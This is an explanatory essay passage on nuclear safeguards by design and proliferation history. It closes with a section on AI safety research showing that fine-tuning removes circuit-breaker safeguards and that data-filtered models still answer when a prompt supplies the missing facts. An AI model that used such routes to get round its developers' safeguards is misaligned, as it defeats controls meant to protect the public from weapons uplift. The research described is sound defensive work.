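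A camera needs a clear view of the fuel route, even when the crane is parked. It also needs power, light and a position where a technician can repair it without a high radiation dose. Whitlock's *Safeguards by Design*, a 2022 article in the IAEA's bulletin, recommends placing IAEA seals in a spent-fuel store where they will not disrupt the operator's work in the years ahead.

Cables are easy to forget, but they have to run from each instrument to the inspectors' computers, sometimes through thick shielding, and then out of the plant if the IAEA is to receive data remotely. Ehinger and Johnson (2009), in *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards*, describe installing data lines in a finished reprocessing plant as nearly impossible. Measurement points raise similar difficulties because a tank that needs recalibrating every few years may stand in a room nobody can enter again.

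### Why large plants need more than accounts

For a given percentage error, the uncertainty in a reprocessing plant's accounts grows with the size of the plant. Ehinger and Johnson report that a small plant at Karlsruhe in Germany produced about 300 kg of plutonium a year from 30 tonnes of spent fuel. Scaling up that ratio gives rough figures for two Japanese plants:

| Plant | Spent fuel per year | Plutonium per year | Uncertainty at 1 per cent | Significant quantities |
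|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karlsruhe | 30 tonnes | 300 kg | 3 kg | 0.4 |
| Tokai | 100 tonnes | 1,000 kg | 10 kg | 1.25 |
| Rokkasho | 800 tonnes | 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 10 |

Suppose that the 80 kg is one standard deviation and that the state removes 8 kg over a year. If inspectors accept a false alarm in 5 per cent of years, they must set the alarm threshold at about 132 kg of missing plutonium (1.645 × 80). Removing 8 kg would raise the chance of an alarm only from 5 to about 6 per cent. The chance would reach 95 per cent only if the state took about 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities.

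Better measurement alone is unlikely to solve this. The uncertainty would have to fall to about 2.4 kg, or 0.03 per cent of the plutonium passing through the plant, to give a 95 per cent chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg.

Inspectors can also close the accounts more often. Rokkasho would handle about 667 kg a month, with an uncertainty of 6.7 kg, so a state that took 8 kg in one month would have about a one-in-three chance of setting off the alarm. But the state could spread the 8 kg over a year, taking about 0.7 kg a month. If all the measurement error were random, the monthly errors would partly cancel and the yearly uncertainty would be about 23 kg (6.7 × √12). But a badly calibrated tank causes an error in the same direction every month, and if all the error were like this, the yearly uncertainty would be 80 kg again. For each monthly account, the operator must also measure or estimate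 what is still in the tanks and pipes, which adds more error.

More than 50 specialists, including experts from five countries, studied the problem between 1988 and 1992 in a forum called LASCAR (Large Scale Reprocessing). According to *Designing and Operating for Safeguards* (Johnson and Ehinger, 2010), the forum recognised that the available measurements could not reliably detect the loss of one significant quantity in time at a plant of this size. Inspectors would also have to follow the material through the plant, which required instruments inside it.

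### Retrofitting at Tokai

The Tokai plant began operating in 1978, and the IAEA had little or no say in its early design. Ehinger and Johnson report that the first attempts to add safeguards produced equipment that was unusable or inadequate. In 1987 the IAEA began an improvement plan that covered 28 needs and lasted about ten years.

Whenever the plant ran, the IAEA kept one inspector there on each of the three daily shifts, and it sent more for the monthly stocktaking. Equipment that took samples without an inspector present would have saved some of this work, but installing it in the finished plant would have been too intrusive and expensive. After years of effort, engineers fitted new instruments to the tanks, and these proved very useful.

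The older plant at Karlsruhe was in some ways easier to inspect, although nobody had designed it for inspection. Its instruments recorded their readings as lines on paper charts, so inspectors could see at a glance what the process was doing, whereas inspectors at later plants had to search databases. To deceive the inspectors at Karlsruhe, an operator would have had to falsify many charts consistently. The plant was also small enough for inspectors to learn their way around it.

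### Building inspection into Rokkasho

Japan decided in the 1980s to build a much larger plant at Rokkasho, in the north of the country. The IAEA started work on it in 1987 and set up a project office in 1991. Whitlock and colleagues present Rokkasho as an early example of safeguards by design, because the IAEA developed its approach alongside the plant.

Johnson and Ehinger report that the IAEA received preliminary design information very early, but the operator's contracts made the design hard to change, and the IAEA did not yet know what it needed. The early contact was therefore of limited use. To benefit from such contact today, a designer would need a contract that allows changes, and the IAEA would need to be able to state its requirements before the drawings are final.

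One expensive mistake involved the tank that receives the dissolved fuel. The plant makes its first accurate measurement of plutonium there, so later accounts depend on it. The instruments blow air through tubes that dip into the liquid and measure its depth from the pressure needed to push out bubbles. The operator had built an exact copy of the tank elsewhere for testing. In the plant, however, the tubes had sheaths to hold them steady during mixing, and air collected under the sheaths and distorted the readings. Engineers discovered this during commissioning, before radioactive fuel had entered. At the IAEA's request, the operator cut the sheaths away, at what Ehinger and Johnson call "great cost and time".

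The plant has more than 50 measuring or monitoring systems and about 70 camera systems. Most of the safeguards equipment tracks nuclear material from the spent-fuel store to the finished powder. If 1,000 litres leave one tank, for example, the next should gain about the same amount. A state that drew off some of the liquid through a hidden pipe would have to conceal the difference between the tanks as well as adjust the yearly accounts.

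These instruments measure volume and density but not the concentration of plutonium, so inspectors still need samples. A laboratory at the plant analyses them, which avoids the delay of shipping them to Austria. The IAEA and Japan have run the laboratory jointly since 2005, according to Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority. Inspectors also check where neptunium goes. The operator declares how much should appear in each stream, including waste, and an unexpected result could mean the plant is not running as declared.

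Material accounting is simpler in the spent-fuel store, but many assemblies move through it. Halbig, Ianakiev and colleagues describe an unattended system that combines cameras with radiation detectors to record when assemblies move, how many, and in which direction. At its busiest, the store was to receive up to 1,000 assemblies in 90 days, or about 11 a day. Without such a system, inspectors would have to watch the deliveries or review large amounts of video.

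Other parts of the plant are less suited to inspection. The sampling equipment can draw from only a few tanks at a time, so inspectors cannot take enough random samples at the monthly stocktaking. Instead, they take fewer samples about every ten days. Calibrating the tanks was slow because engineers often had to set up temporary equipment inside rooms that they would later seal. Johnson and Ehinger recommend installing permanent calibration equipment in future plants.

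The IAEA shares many of the instruments with the Japanese authorities, and some with the operator, to save money and space. But a host state could falsify the data from a shared instrument, so the IAEA needs seals, tamper-evident boxes and ways to confirm that data come from the right instrument and are unaltered. Most of the shared systems at Rokkasho originally had few or none of these protections, and adding them later raised the cost significantly. The IAEA also has to keep its results from the operator until the operator has declared its own, because an operator who knew the inspectors' measurements could adjust its declaration to match.

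Johnson and Ehinger had both published earlier papers on safeguards at Rokkasho. Their account is detailed and frank about failures, which makes it good evidence that late changes were expensive. It does not show how much an earlier start would have saved, because they give no total cost and nobody built a comparable plant without the IAEA's involvement. The number of cameras suggests that designing for inspection can still leave a lot of work, and Johnson and Ehinger thought more creative automated systems might have replaced some of the cameras.

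Before the Rokkasho plant was running, Greenpeace's *Planning for failure* (2004) claimed that its safeguards would be unable to detect the diversion or theft of large quantities of plutonium each year. The arithmetic supports this claim if inspectors rely on accounts alone. They would also have cameras and tank instruments, but no public test has shown how well these would reveal a determined attempt. In 2009 Ehinger and Johnson still described the success of safeguards at Rokkasho as "anticipated". The case also does not show that the instruments deterred anyone, since Japan may not have wanted to divert plutonium.

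### A standard design with instruments included

Canada's CANDU reactors are probably a better example of building in inspection from the start. They refuel while running, so inspectors never get a routine shutdown in which to check the fuel in the core. From the late 1970s, Canadian-supported research produced detectors for fuel leaving the reactor and counters for fuel bundles on their way to storage. Whitlock and colleagues report that these became part of the standard design. Inspectors could then keep track of fuel they could not reach, and a company did not have to solve the problem again each time it sold the same reactor.

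Unattended monitoring was less successful at other plants. In the 1980s the IAEA decided that such a system was worth installing if savings on inspectors' visits and related work would cover its cost within three years. According to Mayhew, former IAEA officials later described the installations as costly, slow and disruptive for operators. They also thought that the compromises needed to fit equipment into existing plants had made safeguards less effective. So a retrofit could meet the three-year test and still work less well than a system designed in from the start.

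### What small and advanced reactors change

Akindele, Bowden and colleagues (2021), in *Nu Tools*, interviewed 41 experts about possible uses for neutrino detectors, which could monitor a reactor from outside. Specialists were satisfied with their present tools for the vast majority of reactors under IAEA safeguards, but not for advanced reactors. Partly for that reason, the study recommended developing the detectors further.

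Whitlock and colleagues count almost a hundred designs for small modular reactors, which companies intend to build largely in factories. In the past, the IAEA could usually adapt a safeguards approach from a similar reactor, and construction often took ten years or more, which gave it time to prepare. For many of the new designs, it may have neither a similar reactor to work from nor as much time. Reactors whose fuel is liquid or held in graphite balls have no individual fuel assemblies for inspectors to count, so the IAEA may also need instruments that take years to develop.

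Sealed cores have a different drawback. They would make the fuel as hard for inspectors to check as for the host state to reach, because a reactor might arrive from the factory with its fuel inside and run for many years without anyone opening it. Inspectors could verify the fuel at the factory, seal the reactor and then rely on the seal. But Mayhew points out that many of the designs come from nuclear-weapon states, which have no obligation to let the IAEA verify fuel on their territory. The IAEA might therefore have no right to see the fuel when it is easiest to check, so the supplier and the customer would have to arrange access in advance.

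Some companies want to put small reactors at mines or in isolated towns. Williams (2023), in *Systems Engineering for International Nuclear Safeguards*, warns that a fleet spread over a large area would make routine measurements, environmental sampling and timely visits harder. Inspectors are also unlikely to arrive unannounced if they have to charter a plane. Remote monitoring could replace some visits, but it requires a reliable and secure data connection, which many such places lack.

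Even a familiar type of reactor can need more inspection in a new setting. Several units may share one fuel store, or a compact building may leave little room for cameras. The IAEA also compares a reactor's output with its declared operation. If the reactor supplies heat to a town and makes hydrogen as well as electricity, inspectors have to monitor all three outputs. Otherwise, they might not notice if the operator ran it harder than declared.

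### SMART100 and the 2026 symposium

In 2018 the IAEA began a programme in which states could put reactor designers in touch with its safeguards department. Each project is supposed to end in a technical report, written jointly with the designer, that the IAEA can use if a state later builds the reactor. Whitlock and colleagues acknowledge that progress was slower than expected because it depended on how much time companies could spare.

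The first of these reports was expected to cover South Korea's SMART100, a water-cooled reactor that generates up to 110 megawatts of electricity. World Nuclear News' *South Korea to submit safeguards report for SMR design* reports that the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute planned to submit the report in 2025. The IAEA official in charge welcomed it as the programme's first result and said that the IAEA was starting to finalise it internally. Neither organisation seems to have announced the outcome by December 2026, but this may mean little because the IAEA intended the reports for internal use.

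The institute went too far in describing SMART100 as the first small reactor to gain international recognition for both safety and safeguards. The IAEA does not approve designs, as Mayhew explains, although some companies approach it hoping for a "stamp of approval". South Korean regulators had approved the standard design in 2024, before the institute submitted the safeguards report, so any large change the IAEA wanted might have meant reopening an approved design. SMART100 is also one of the easier cases, because inspectors have long experience with water-cooled reactors. A report on a molten salt reactor would be a better test of the programme.

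The IAEA's safeguards symposium, held every four years, opened in Vienna on 9 November 2026. Before it opened, *IAEA's non-proliferation safeguards and industry's role* (Madden, 2026) described safeguards by design as a central focus of a training day for engineers and newcomer countries. At the opening, the head of the safeguards department, Massimo Aparo, listed closer work with companies and regulators on plant design among the achievements since 2022, according to *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (Xinhua, 2026). This is progress in getting people to talk, but it may take years to find out whether the plants they build need less inspection.

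The IAEA reports that in 2025 it carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, checked more than 24,000 seals and maintained nearly 1,400 cameras. Rokkasho's 70 or so camera systems are therefore a substantial commitment for a single site. The IAEA's regular budget has grown little beyond inflation since the 1980s, so many new reactors that each needed a special approach could strain it badly.

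### Why designers wait

The company that designs a reactor pays for early safeguards work, but most of the savings go to the operator and the IAEA, so the designer has little financial reason to do it. Whitlock and colleagues report that designers also worry about spending money before they have a customer and about changes in inspection policy. The operator and the state are legally responsible for safeguards, so a designer can leave them until later without breaking any rule.

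Mayhew calls the result a "Catch-22". The IAEA looks to governments and companies to act, governments look to companies, and companies, if they think of safeguards at all, look to the IAEA. The IAEA hesitates to approach individual companies because it might appear to favour them over their competitors, and some governments have the same concern. It also cannot simply hand out a specification, because it decides its approach case by case. Designers in nuclear-weapon states may never have seen an IAEA inspection, because the IAEA inspects few civil plants there.

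The IAEA replies that a reactor that is easy to inspect will be a better product. Westinghouse, the American reactor company, examined this claim for its very small eVinci reactor. It considered added capital and operating costs, extra design work, uncertainty about cost and timing, and access to countries that require safeguards. By 2023 it had concluded that the overall effect was positive. This is encouraging, but it is one company's assessment of its own product, and no customer has yet had years of inspections to judge it by. A company in a nuclear-weapon state that expects to sell only at home would have less to gain.

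Mayhew also says that the US Department of Energy made safety a standard part of design between 2005 and 2008. A later study by Pacific Northwest National Laboratory found that this effort had strong support from senior management, and that there was much less pressure to adopt safeguards by design. Operators have a more direct reason to care about safety, because an accident would harm them and their neighbours, while a poorly placed safeguards camera mainly reduces other countries' confidence in the plant.

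### Purchase contracts, licences and the Euratom rules

A customer could require safeguards by design in its purchase contract. This would give the designer a commercial reason to act and would need no new law, but the contract may come too late to affect the basic design. The approach is also least likely to work in the states where safeguards matter most, because a host state that secretly wanted weapons would have little reason to ask for a plant that was easy to inspect.

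National regulators can act earlier, during the reviews that often precede a licence application, and they can refuse a licence. As of 2024, Mayhew knew of no state that required safeguards by design in licensing. The IAEA official who commented on SMART100 said that many countries were starting to include it. A licence requirement in the exporting country would be particularly useful, because it would not depend on the buyer's motives. But a regulator that deals only with plants at home may know little about inspections abroad, and might make companies fill in forms without improving the design.

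The European Union has gone further with *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025), in force since 6 July 2025. Euratom, the European nuclear community, has its own inspectors, who work alongside the IAEA's. For larger new installations, operators must now send a preliminary declaration as soon as they have defined the main design options, and no later than their first application for a construction licence. The complete declaration is due at least 200 days before the first nuclear material arrives. Inspectors have six months to send initial comments or ask for more information.

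The regulation makes early disclosure compulsory, but does not directly require a design that is easy to inspect. For instance, operators may choose whether to include drawings of the expected flows and stores of nuclear material in the early information, although these would be some of the most useful documents for planning an inspection. The Commission can later issue a binding decision on each plant's measurement points, cameras and seals, but it has to take technical constraints into account, and these could well include walls that are already built. The Commission will also publish guidelines, but the Council of the European Union's *Statement by the Council and the Commission* (2025) describes them as non-binding.

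The regulation applies to organisations planning to set up a plant, even before they have a licence. A company that only sells designs may therefore have no duty to declare anything until it has a customer. But the regulation covers civil plants in France, a nuclear-weapon state, so French designers will have to deal with inspectors at home before they export. It also includes new questionnaires for geological repositories and for the plants that pack spent fuel into containers for burial. Early planning is especially important for these facilities, because inspectors cannot easily recount fuel once it is underground.

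One of the first companies to use the new procedure was Newcleo, which is developing a lead-cooled fast reactor and hopes to have one running in France as early as 2032. World Nuclear News' *Newcleo submits SMR design for Euratom safeguards review* (2025) reports that the company expects the review to take about two years, alongside the French safety process. Newcleo intends to include safeguards in the design it submits for a licence by the end of 2027, so Euratom's inspectors can ask for changes before the reactor is built.

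## How states that sought weapons got their material

Barriers and cameras in a declared plant matter only if a state seeking weapons would otherwise have used that plant. Few such states have relied on their power reactors. The table compares four that took different routes.

| State | Source of the material | IAEA inspectors at the source | Relevant design features |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, up to its 1974 test | Plutonium from a research reactor | None | Natural uranium and heavy water, well suited to making plutonium |
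| Iraq, up to 1991 | Secret enrichment, unfinished | None, though they visited declared sites | Centrifuges, which are easier to hide than older enrichment plants |
| North Korea, up to its 2006 test | Plutonium from a reactor built in secret | From 1992 to 2002, with interruptions | Natural uranium, so no need for imported enriched fuel |
| Iran, up to 2026 | Enriched uranium from centrifuge plants; no known weapon | From 2003 to June 2025 | Centrifuges that can make reactor fuel or weapons material |

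### India, Iraq and North Korea

India's 1974 test used plutonium from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In *Attempts to Reduce the Proliferation Risks of Nuclear Power*, Marvin Miller (2001) traces India's opportunity to suppliers' eagerness to sell and to the refusal of Homi Bhabha, who led the Indian programme, to accept "colonialism" in nuclear matters. India had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it had no legal duty to let inspectors into plants it built itself. The reactor's design also had practically no barriers for India to overcome.

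Iraq had joined the treaty, and inspectors visited its declared research reactors. Israel bombed one of them, Osirak, in 1981. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq and thought that a weapons capability by the 1990s would depend on Iraq soon buying a large reactor, preferably a power reactor. Iraq instead acquired enrichment technology, largely without other countries' knowledge. It was probably only a few years from a crude weapon when the 1991 Gulf War ended the programme, according to *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Nicholas Miller, 2017).

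According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, at least two experts from a German company gave Iraq centrifuge blueprints, and Iraq planned to have 500 of the machines running together in 1996. Intelligence agencies had noticed Iraq's purchases in Europe but learned the full extent of the programme only after the war.

After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq turned to its declared material and began a crash project to extract highly enriched uranium from research-reactor fuel under IAEA safeguards. The Gulf War stopped the work. Low-enriched reactor fuel might have been an effective built-in barrier, because Iraq would have needed a working enrichment plant to make weapons material from it and did not yet have one.

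North Korea began building a reactor at Yongbyon in 1980. The United States noticed the construction in 1982, but took two more years to realise that the reactor was large enough to suit plutonium production. North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 and did not formally tell the IAEA about its reactors until 1992. Nicholas Miller reports that by then the IAEA's analysis suggested the country probably had enough plutonium for one or two bombs. Satellite images from the early 2000s showed no power lines running from the reactors.

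Under a 1994 agreement, North Korea froze its plutonium programme and an American-led consortium was to build it light-water power reactors. Construction began in 2002 and stopped the next year, so nobody found out whether the change of reactor type would have restrained the country. North Korea also bought centrifuge technology from the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had taken designs from Urenco, a European enrichment company. But its first test, in 2006, used plutonium, as Montgomery points out in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, so the network did not bring that test forward.

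### Iran's declared and missing plants

Iran has used both hidden and declared plants. An opposition group exposed its enrichment site at Natanz in 2002. In 2003 Iran told the IAEA that it had started work on centrifuges in 1985, so inspectors had missed the programme for about 18 years. Iran then enriched uranium in declared plants that inspectors visited regularly, eventually to 60 per cent.

The IAEA puts Iran's stock of this material at 440.9 kg, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). If all of it is at 60 per cent, it contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, between ten and eleven times the IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kg for highly enriched uranium. This fits the estimate by the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, that Iran could make as many as ten bombs. Grossi added that this did not mean Iran had one, and Iran says its programme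 is peaceful.

Inspections let other governments know what Iran was making and how much, but the stock kept growing. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed the enrichment plants, and the IAEA has not been able to verify the material since, although its guidelines call for monthly checks. In November 2026 Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the American president was threatening further attacks.

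Since the bombing, inspectors have visited only one Iranian plant, the Bushehr power station, most recently in September 2026. This plant worries them least, because its reactor runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5 per cent.

IAEA inspectors have never seen the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, and the agency planned to inspect it the next day, when the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency as admitting that it does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. Safeguards by design cannot help when inspectors don't know where the plant is. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at the IAEA board on 19 November.

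### Sweden's choice of reactor

Sweden, which never reached a full weapons programme, is the clearest case of a reactor's design slowing a weapons effort. It started its nuclear energy programme in the late 1940s partly to prepare for a bomb, planning to generate electricity and make plutonium as a by-product. But, as Nicholas Miller recounts, the reactors used heavy water from the United States, and military use would have violated the spirit of the two countries' agreement. Sweden also lacked a reprocessing plant, and its power programme was too small to make one economical before 1975.

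By 1963 Swedish officials had found that light-water reactors were more economical. These reactors produce lower-quality plutonium, and Sweden would have to buy enriched fuel for them from the United States, which would insist on inspections. The United States kept the price of enriched uranium low then to encourage countries to choose light-water reactors.

Nicholas Miller considers this dependence a significant reason why Sweden gave up the idea of a bomb, though not the only one. The lower-quality plutonium was a fairly weak obstacle, since calculations show that such plutonium is still usable. The design also made Sweden rely on an American supplier, which probably mattered more.

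France's desire for nuclear weapons influenced its choice of reactor. Its officials chose gas-cooled graphite reactors, which could make weapons-grade plutonium without foreign supplies, and used them for both electricity and bombs.

### Statistical studies of civil nuclear programmes

Countries that sought weapons are a poor sample for judging the proliferation risk of civil nuclear power, because that sample excludes countries that built power stations but never sought weapons. Statistical studies include both groups.

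In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) analysed more than 2,000 agreements on civil nuclear cooperation that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. Fuhrmann found this risk even with help that looks harmless, such as training scientists or supplying power reactors, and concluded that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist. Four other specialists replied to the article in *Correspondence* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010), published in the same journal.

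Nicholas Miller asked the narrower question of whether countries with power reactors are more likely to seek weapons. Of the 17 countries that sought weapons after 1954, ten had a power reactor running or under construction at some point during the effort. Only Argentina had one running beforehand, and historians dispute whether it ever wanted a bomb. Another 28 countries had power programmes but never went as far as seeking weapons, although a few, including Sweden, explored the option.

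The main analysis covers the years 1954 to 2000 and treats each country in each year as one observation. It compares a country's reactors in one year with whether it began a weapons programme in the next:

| Power reactors | Observations | Chance of starting a weapons programme |
|---|---|---|
| None running | 5,606 | 0.25% a year |
| At least one running | 592 | 0.17% a year |
| None running or under construction | 5,418 | 0.20% a year |
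| At least one running or under construction | 780 | 0.51% a year |

The first comparison suggests that power programmes slightly reduce the risk, and the second that they more than double it. Neither difference is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Both comparisons rest on very few cases. The second includes about four new weapons programmes in the group with reactors and 11 in the group without. One of the four is Iran's, which began while work on the Bushehr reactor was suspended. If Miller leaves Iran out, the result is no longer close to significant.

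Countries with reactors also tend to be richer and more industrial, which could itself make weapons easier to build. Miller therefore ran nine regression models, six of them with controls for factors such as industry, wealth and security threats. The estimated effect of power programmes was negative in seven models, and he could not distinguish it from zero in any of the nine. After controls for industry and wealth, having a power programme, by the broadest measure, went with 40 per cent higher odds of starting a weapons programme, while industrial capacity went with about seven times the odds. Miller acknowledges that with so few cases the tests might miss a real effect.

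Among countries that sought weapons, four out of nine with power programmes succeeded, compared with three out of eight without. North Korea could belong in either group, because construction of its light-water reactors began and then stopped before its first test. If Miller counts it as having a power programme, the success rates change from 44 and 37.5 per cent to 50 and about 29 per cent, so this one case widens the gap from about 7 percentage points to about 21.

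Miller's explanation is that power programmes make weapons technically easier but politically harder to acquire, because countries with reactors attract more attention and sanctions can cut off their fuel. In 60 declassified American intelligence assessments, analysts underestimated the weapons programmes of countries with power reactors 15 per cent of the time and overestimated them 48 per cent of the time. For other countries, they underestimated 52 per cent of the time and overestimated 15 per cent. The analysts were more suspicious of countries with power programmes, but hardly more accurate about them. Governments that release such documents may have withheld some of the more embarrassing ones.

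The United States had sanctions in place against countries with a nuclear power programme in 29 per cent of the years in which they were pursuing weapons, compared with 9 per cent for countries without one.

Fuhrmann and Nicholas Miller disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Fuhrmann could be right that nuclear assistance raises the risk of proliferation even if Miller is right that a working power programme adds little to it. A nuclear assistance agreement may cover only training or research, and more than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. Such a country may gain useful knowledge without becoming dependent on imported fuel.

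A government that already wants a bomb may sign agreements to get help, in which case the weapons effort partly explains the agreements. Neither study settles whether proliferation-resistant reactors are safer. Miller's variables record whether a country had power reactors and how many, but don't distinguish a Swedish light-water reactor from a French graphite one.

### Kemp on the spread of centrifuges

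A state may not need a civil programme to get weapons material. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that nearly any state could now build the basic gas centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or export-controlled parts. A plant using these centrifuges would also be very hard to detect.

The evidence comes from the history of 21 centrifuge programmes and from interviews with technical directors in nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp explains that technology was once a barrier, but became less of one in the 1970s and 1980s as ordinary engineering became good enough to build centrifuges. Fourteen countries succeeded with few people and modest equipment, according to Nextgov's *Expert*, a news report on the study. Kemp concludes that governments should pay more attention to the reasons states want weapons,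 including security threats and prestige.

A state still has to be able to run a research programme. Kemp names Libya, and possibly Iraq, as countries held back by their own institutions, and accepts that technology controls can make such weaknesses worse. Controls also help restrict more powerful centrifuges and non-centrifuge routes to a weapon.

This argument greatly weakens the case for built-in barriers as a complete answer, because a state can avoid a reactor's barriers by not using the reactor. That doesn't mean most states will. Italy and Sweden both developed centrifuges but built no weapons. Kemp thinks most such states are content with having the capability and value their economic and security ties with countries that oppose proliferation.

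### What a limited barrier is worth

*The Myth of Proliferation-Resistant Technology* (Acton, 2009) starts from a 1968 article by the ecologist Garrett Hardin, who held that some problems, such as population growth, have no technical solution. Acton applies this to reactors and reprocessing plants that their promoters call proliferation resistant, arguing that a state's wish for a bomb is political and that a new fuel or plant cannot remove it.

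This argument is a persuasive warning against overselling technical measures, and INFCE had also concluded that they could do little against states. But the argument is about solving the problem, and Acton notes that some of these initiatives aim only to reduce it. Like a lock, a technical barrier can be useful even if it doesn't change the motives of those it is meant to stop.

Built-in barriers hinder weaker states most, so they also raise the problem of discrimination. Pilat sees three possible outcomes: every country accepts the measures, stronger countries impose them on those least able to afford them, or everybody ignores them. Marvin Miller raises a similar objection to plans that would confine sensitive plants to a few international centres. Countries outside the centres would have to accept limits on their own programmes, and many would see such plans as a way for the weapon states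 to keep their monopoly.

Supporters of built-in barriers can reply that delay and visibility are valuable even if every barrier eventually fails. Khan's network supports this, because its customers got less than they paid for. Montgomery explains that Khan had taken incomplete plans for a complicated centrifuge that Urenco had already abandoned. Kemp estimates that Pakistan needed six years to complete its centrifuge design, while countries that developed simpler machines themselves needed two years on average. Khan's customers also bought the same kinds of parts, which made the trade easier to trace. American and British intelligence knew by 2000 that he was supplying Libya, and in 2003 the two governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts there. When Libya gave up its programme that December, much of its equipment was still in boxes.

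Civil nuclear power programmes give other countries leverage over states that seek weapons. Taiwan and South Korea both abandoned weapons programmes in the late 1970s, partly because the United States threatened to cut off their nuclear supplies. At a meeting in 1977, most of the Taiwanese officials said that Taiwan had to accept the American demands, because it expected to get half its electricity from nuclear plants and the United States controlled the fuel. Both countries also relied on the United States for their defence, so fuel was only part of the pressure.

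How long a barrier in a declared plant delays a state depends on the state's other ways of getting material. If a state could get its material from a declared plant in two years or from a secret one in five, a barrier that added two years to the declared route would delay it by two years. A barrier that added ten years would delay it by only three, because the state would switch to the secret plant. Kemp's findings suggest that the secret route has become shorter, which reduces the longest delay that any barrier in a declared plant can cause.

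Early detection also helps only if someone acts in the time it provides. North Korea carried out its first nuclear test 24 years after the United States noticed the Yongbyon reactor. Detection is even less reliable when a state makes its own centrifuges, because the state may leave no trail of foreign purchases.

### Why power stations have supplied so few weapons

There are at least three explanations for this, and all may be partly true. Inspectors and built-in barriers may deter states from using their power stations for weapons. A reactor or enrichment plant built for the purpose may suit a weapons programme better, because the state can choose its size and keep it secret. Or most countries that build power stations may have little interest in weapons.

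A supporter of safeguards would favour the first explanation and a sceptic the second, and both could cite the same short list of weapons made with material from power stations. Similarly, if a town fits strong locks to its front doors and burglars then enter through the windows, few doors will be forced and the locks will look very successful. The locks may have prevented some burglaries, but no one can tell how many by counting forced doors.

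Comparing cases gives limited evidence that inspections pushed weapons work out of declared plants. India and France used reactors with a civil purpose when no inspections prevented it, whereas Iraq and North Korea hid their main weapons work after joining the treaty or before declaring it. But Israel secretly built a reactor and reprocessing plant in the late 1950s, before the treaty existed, so some states prefer dedicated plants for other reasons. Centrifuge technology also spread in the same decades as treaty inspections and would have made hidden plants more attractive even without them.

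Nicholas Miller considers whether other countries kept power reactors away from the riskiest states, which would make power programmes look safer than they are. The United States and others tried to stop Libya and Iran from building power reactors and succeeded only with Libya, so such denials were probably rare. A difference in motives between countries with and without power programmes is harder to rule out. Countries with programmes were more likely to have allies with nuclear weapons, and Miller's models control for this, but no model can include a government's private intentions.

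The effects of design and inspection are even harder to separate. A country that bought a light-water reactor usually got imported fuel, foreign technicians and IAEA inspectors along with it. Iran's Bushehr reactor has all three, so nobody can tell from its record what its design would have achieved without them.

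## Experiments in building restraint into AI models

AI researchers can compare copies of a model with and without a safeguard to see what difference it makes, but nobody can run the Bushehr reactor again without its inspectors.

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. In pretraining, a developer trains the model on text, usually hundreds of billions of tokens (words or parts of words) or more, adjusting these numbers until it predicts text well. Fine-tuning continues the training on far fewer examples and mostly changes how the model answers. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model again, so the publisher of an open-weight model must assume that some users will.

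People use "built-in safety" for three different properties. One model may be unable to tell a user how to make a virus more dangerous because its developer removed the relevant text from the training data. Another may contain the knowledge but tend to refuse because its developer rewarded refusals of such requests. The third property is durability, which is how much retraining it takes before either model gives a useful answer. Some developers use special training to increase it.

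When a model does not answer a question, the user often cannot tell whether it is unable to answer or is refusing to. Researchers can usually find out by retraining the model, because knowledge it still has tends to come back quickly.

### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering a model's training text could make it unable to help with dangerous tasks. Most of the team worked at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, or at the UK government's AI Security Institute. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens per model. One was trained on unfiltered text, and the others on text without material on biology that might help someone make a biological weapon.

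The filter began with a list of technical terms. Its strict version dropped every document containing at least two of them, which removed 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4 per cent in a shorter final stage. In a milder version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents from the final stage and removed about 5 per cent of that stage's documents. Filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing that went into training.

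The team measured related but fairly harmless knowledge with a multiple-choice test called WMDP-Bio. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. The team therefore left out questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others, on which the filtered models did no better than chance.

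The researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities in tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. They acknowledge that removing so much text may have effects that standard tests miss.

They then retrained the models on the kind of biology text they had filtered out. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining (each step adjusts the weights once) on about 300 million tokens. That was more than ten times what the alternative safeguards withstood. The main alternative was circuit breaking, extra training after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. Even retraining on unrelated text soon undid circuit breaking, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. A company that adapts an open-weight model to its own documents could therefore remove circuit breaking by accident.

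Filtering failed when the prompt supplied the missing information. The team wrote 1,000 questions and asked each one with and without a scientific abstract that contained the answer. The filtered models did well with the abstract because they could still read and use a passage about facts they lacked. Circuit breaking helped because it also disrupted the model's use of the passage, but no combination of safeguards withstood retraining combined with a supplied passage.

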